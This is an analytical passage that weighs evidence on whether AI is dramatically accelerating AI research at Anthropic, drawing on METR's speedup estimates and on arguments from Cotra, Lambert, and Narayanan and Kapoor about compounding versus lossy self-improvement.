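Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic" acceleration. The company's safety policy sets the threshold at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and requires that AI be a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

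The extrapolation assumes that faster progress speeds up later progress by enough to overcome whatever is getting harder. A company whose pace doubled only once, because AI took over the easier half of the work, would have produced the same data so far. Estimates of Anthropic's speedup rose within a couple of months, from at least 1.5 and then 1.7 in the company's own reports to 1.9 in METR's, but this doesn't settle whether progress is compounding. METR attributed part of the increase from 1.7 to its inclusion of newer, unreleased models.

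Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains openly available language models, expects a weaker process, which he calls "lossy self-improvement" in a 2026 essay of that name. He thinks AI models will become central to building their successors, but that friction will reduce the gain in every round and each additional agent will add less than the last. In terms of the multiplier, he predicts a useful loop that stays below the threshold.

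In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor noted that the number of AI papers was doubling in less than two years. They doubted that progress had kept pace, because researchers crowd around popular ideas. AI researchers trained on that literature, and copied a million times, could crowd even more. If so, the company's million AI engineers would produce far less than a million engineers' worth of new ideas.

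METR's finding is the strongest evidence against the view that AI only adds to the volume of research, because it concerns the models produced rather than the amount of work done. But the index behind it favors tasks whose results are easy to check. Companies can also train their models most easily on these tasks, and their agents can most easily test their own work on them, so AI research may be speeding up most in the areas where progress is easiest to measure.
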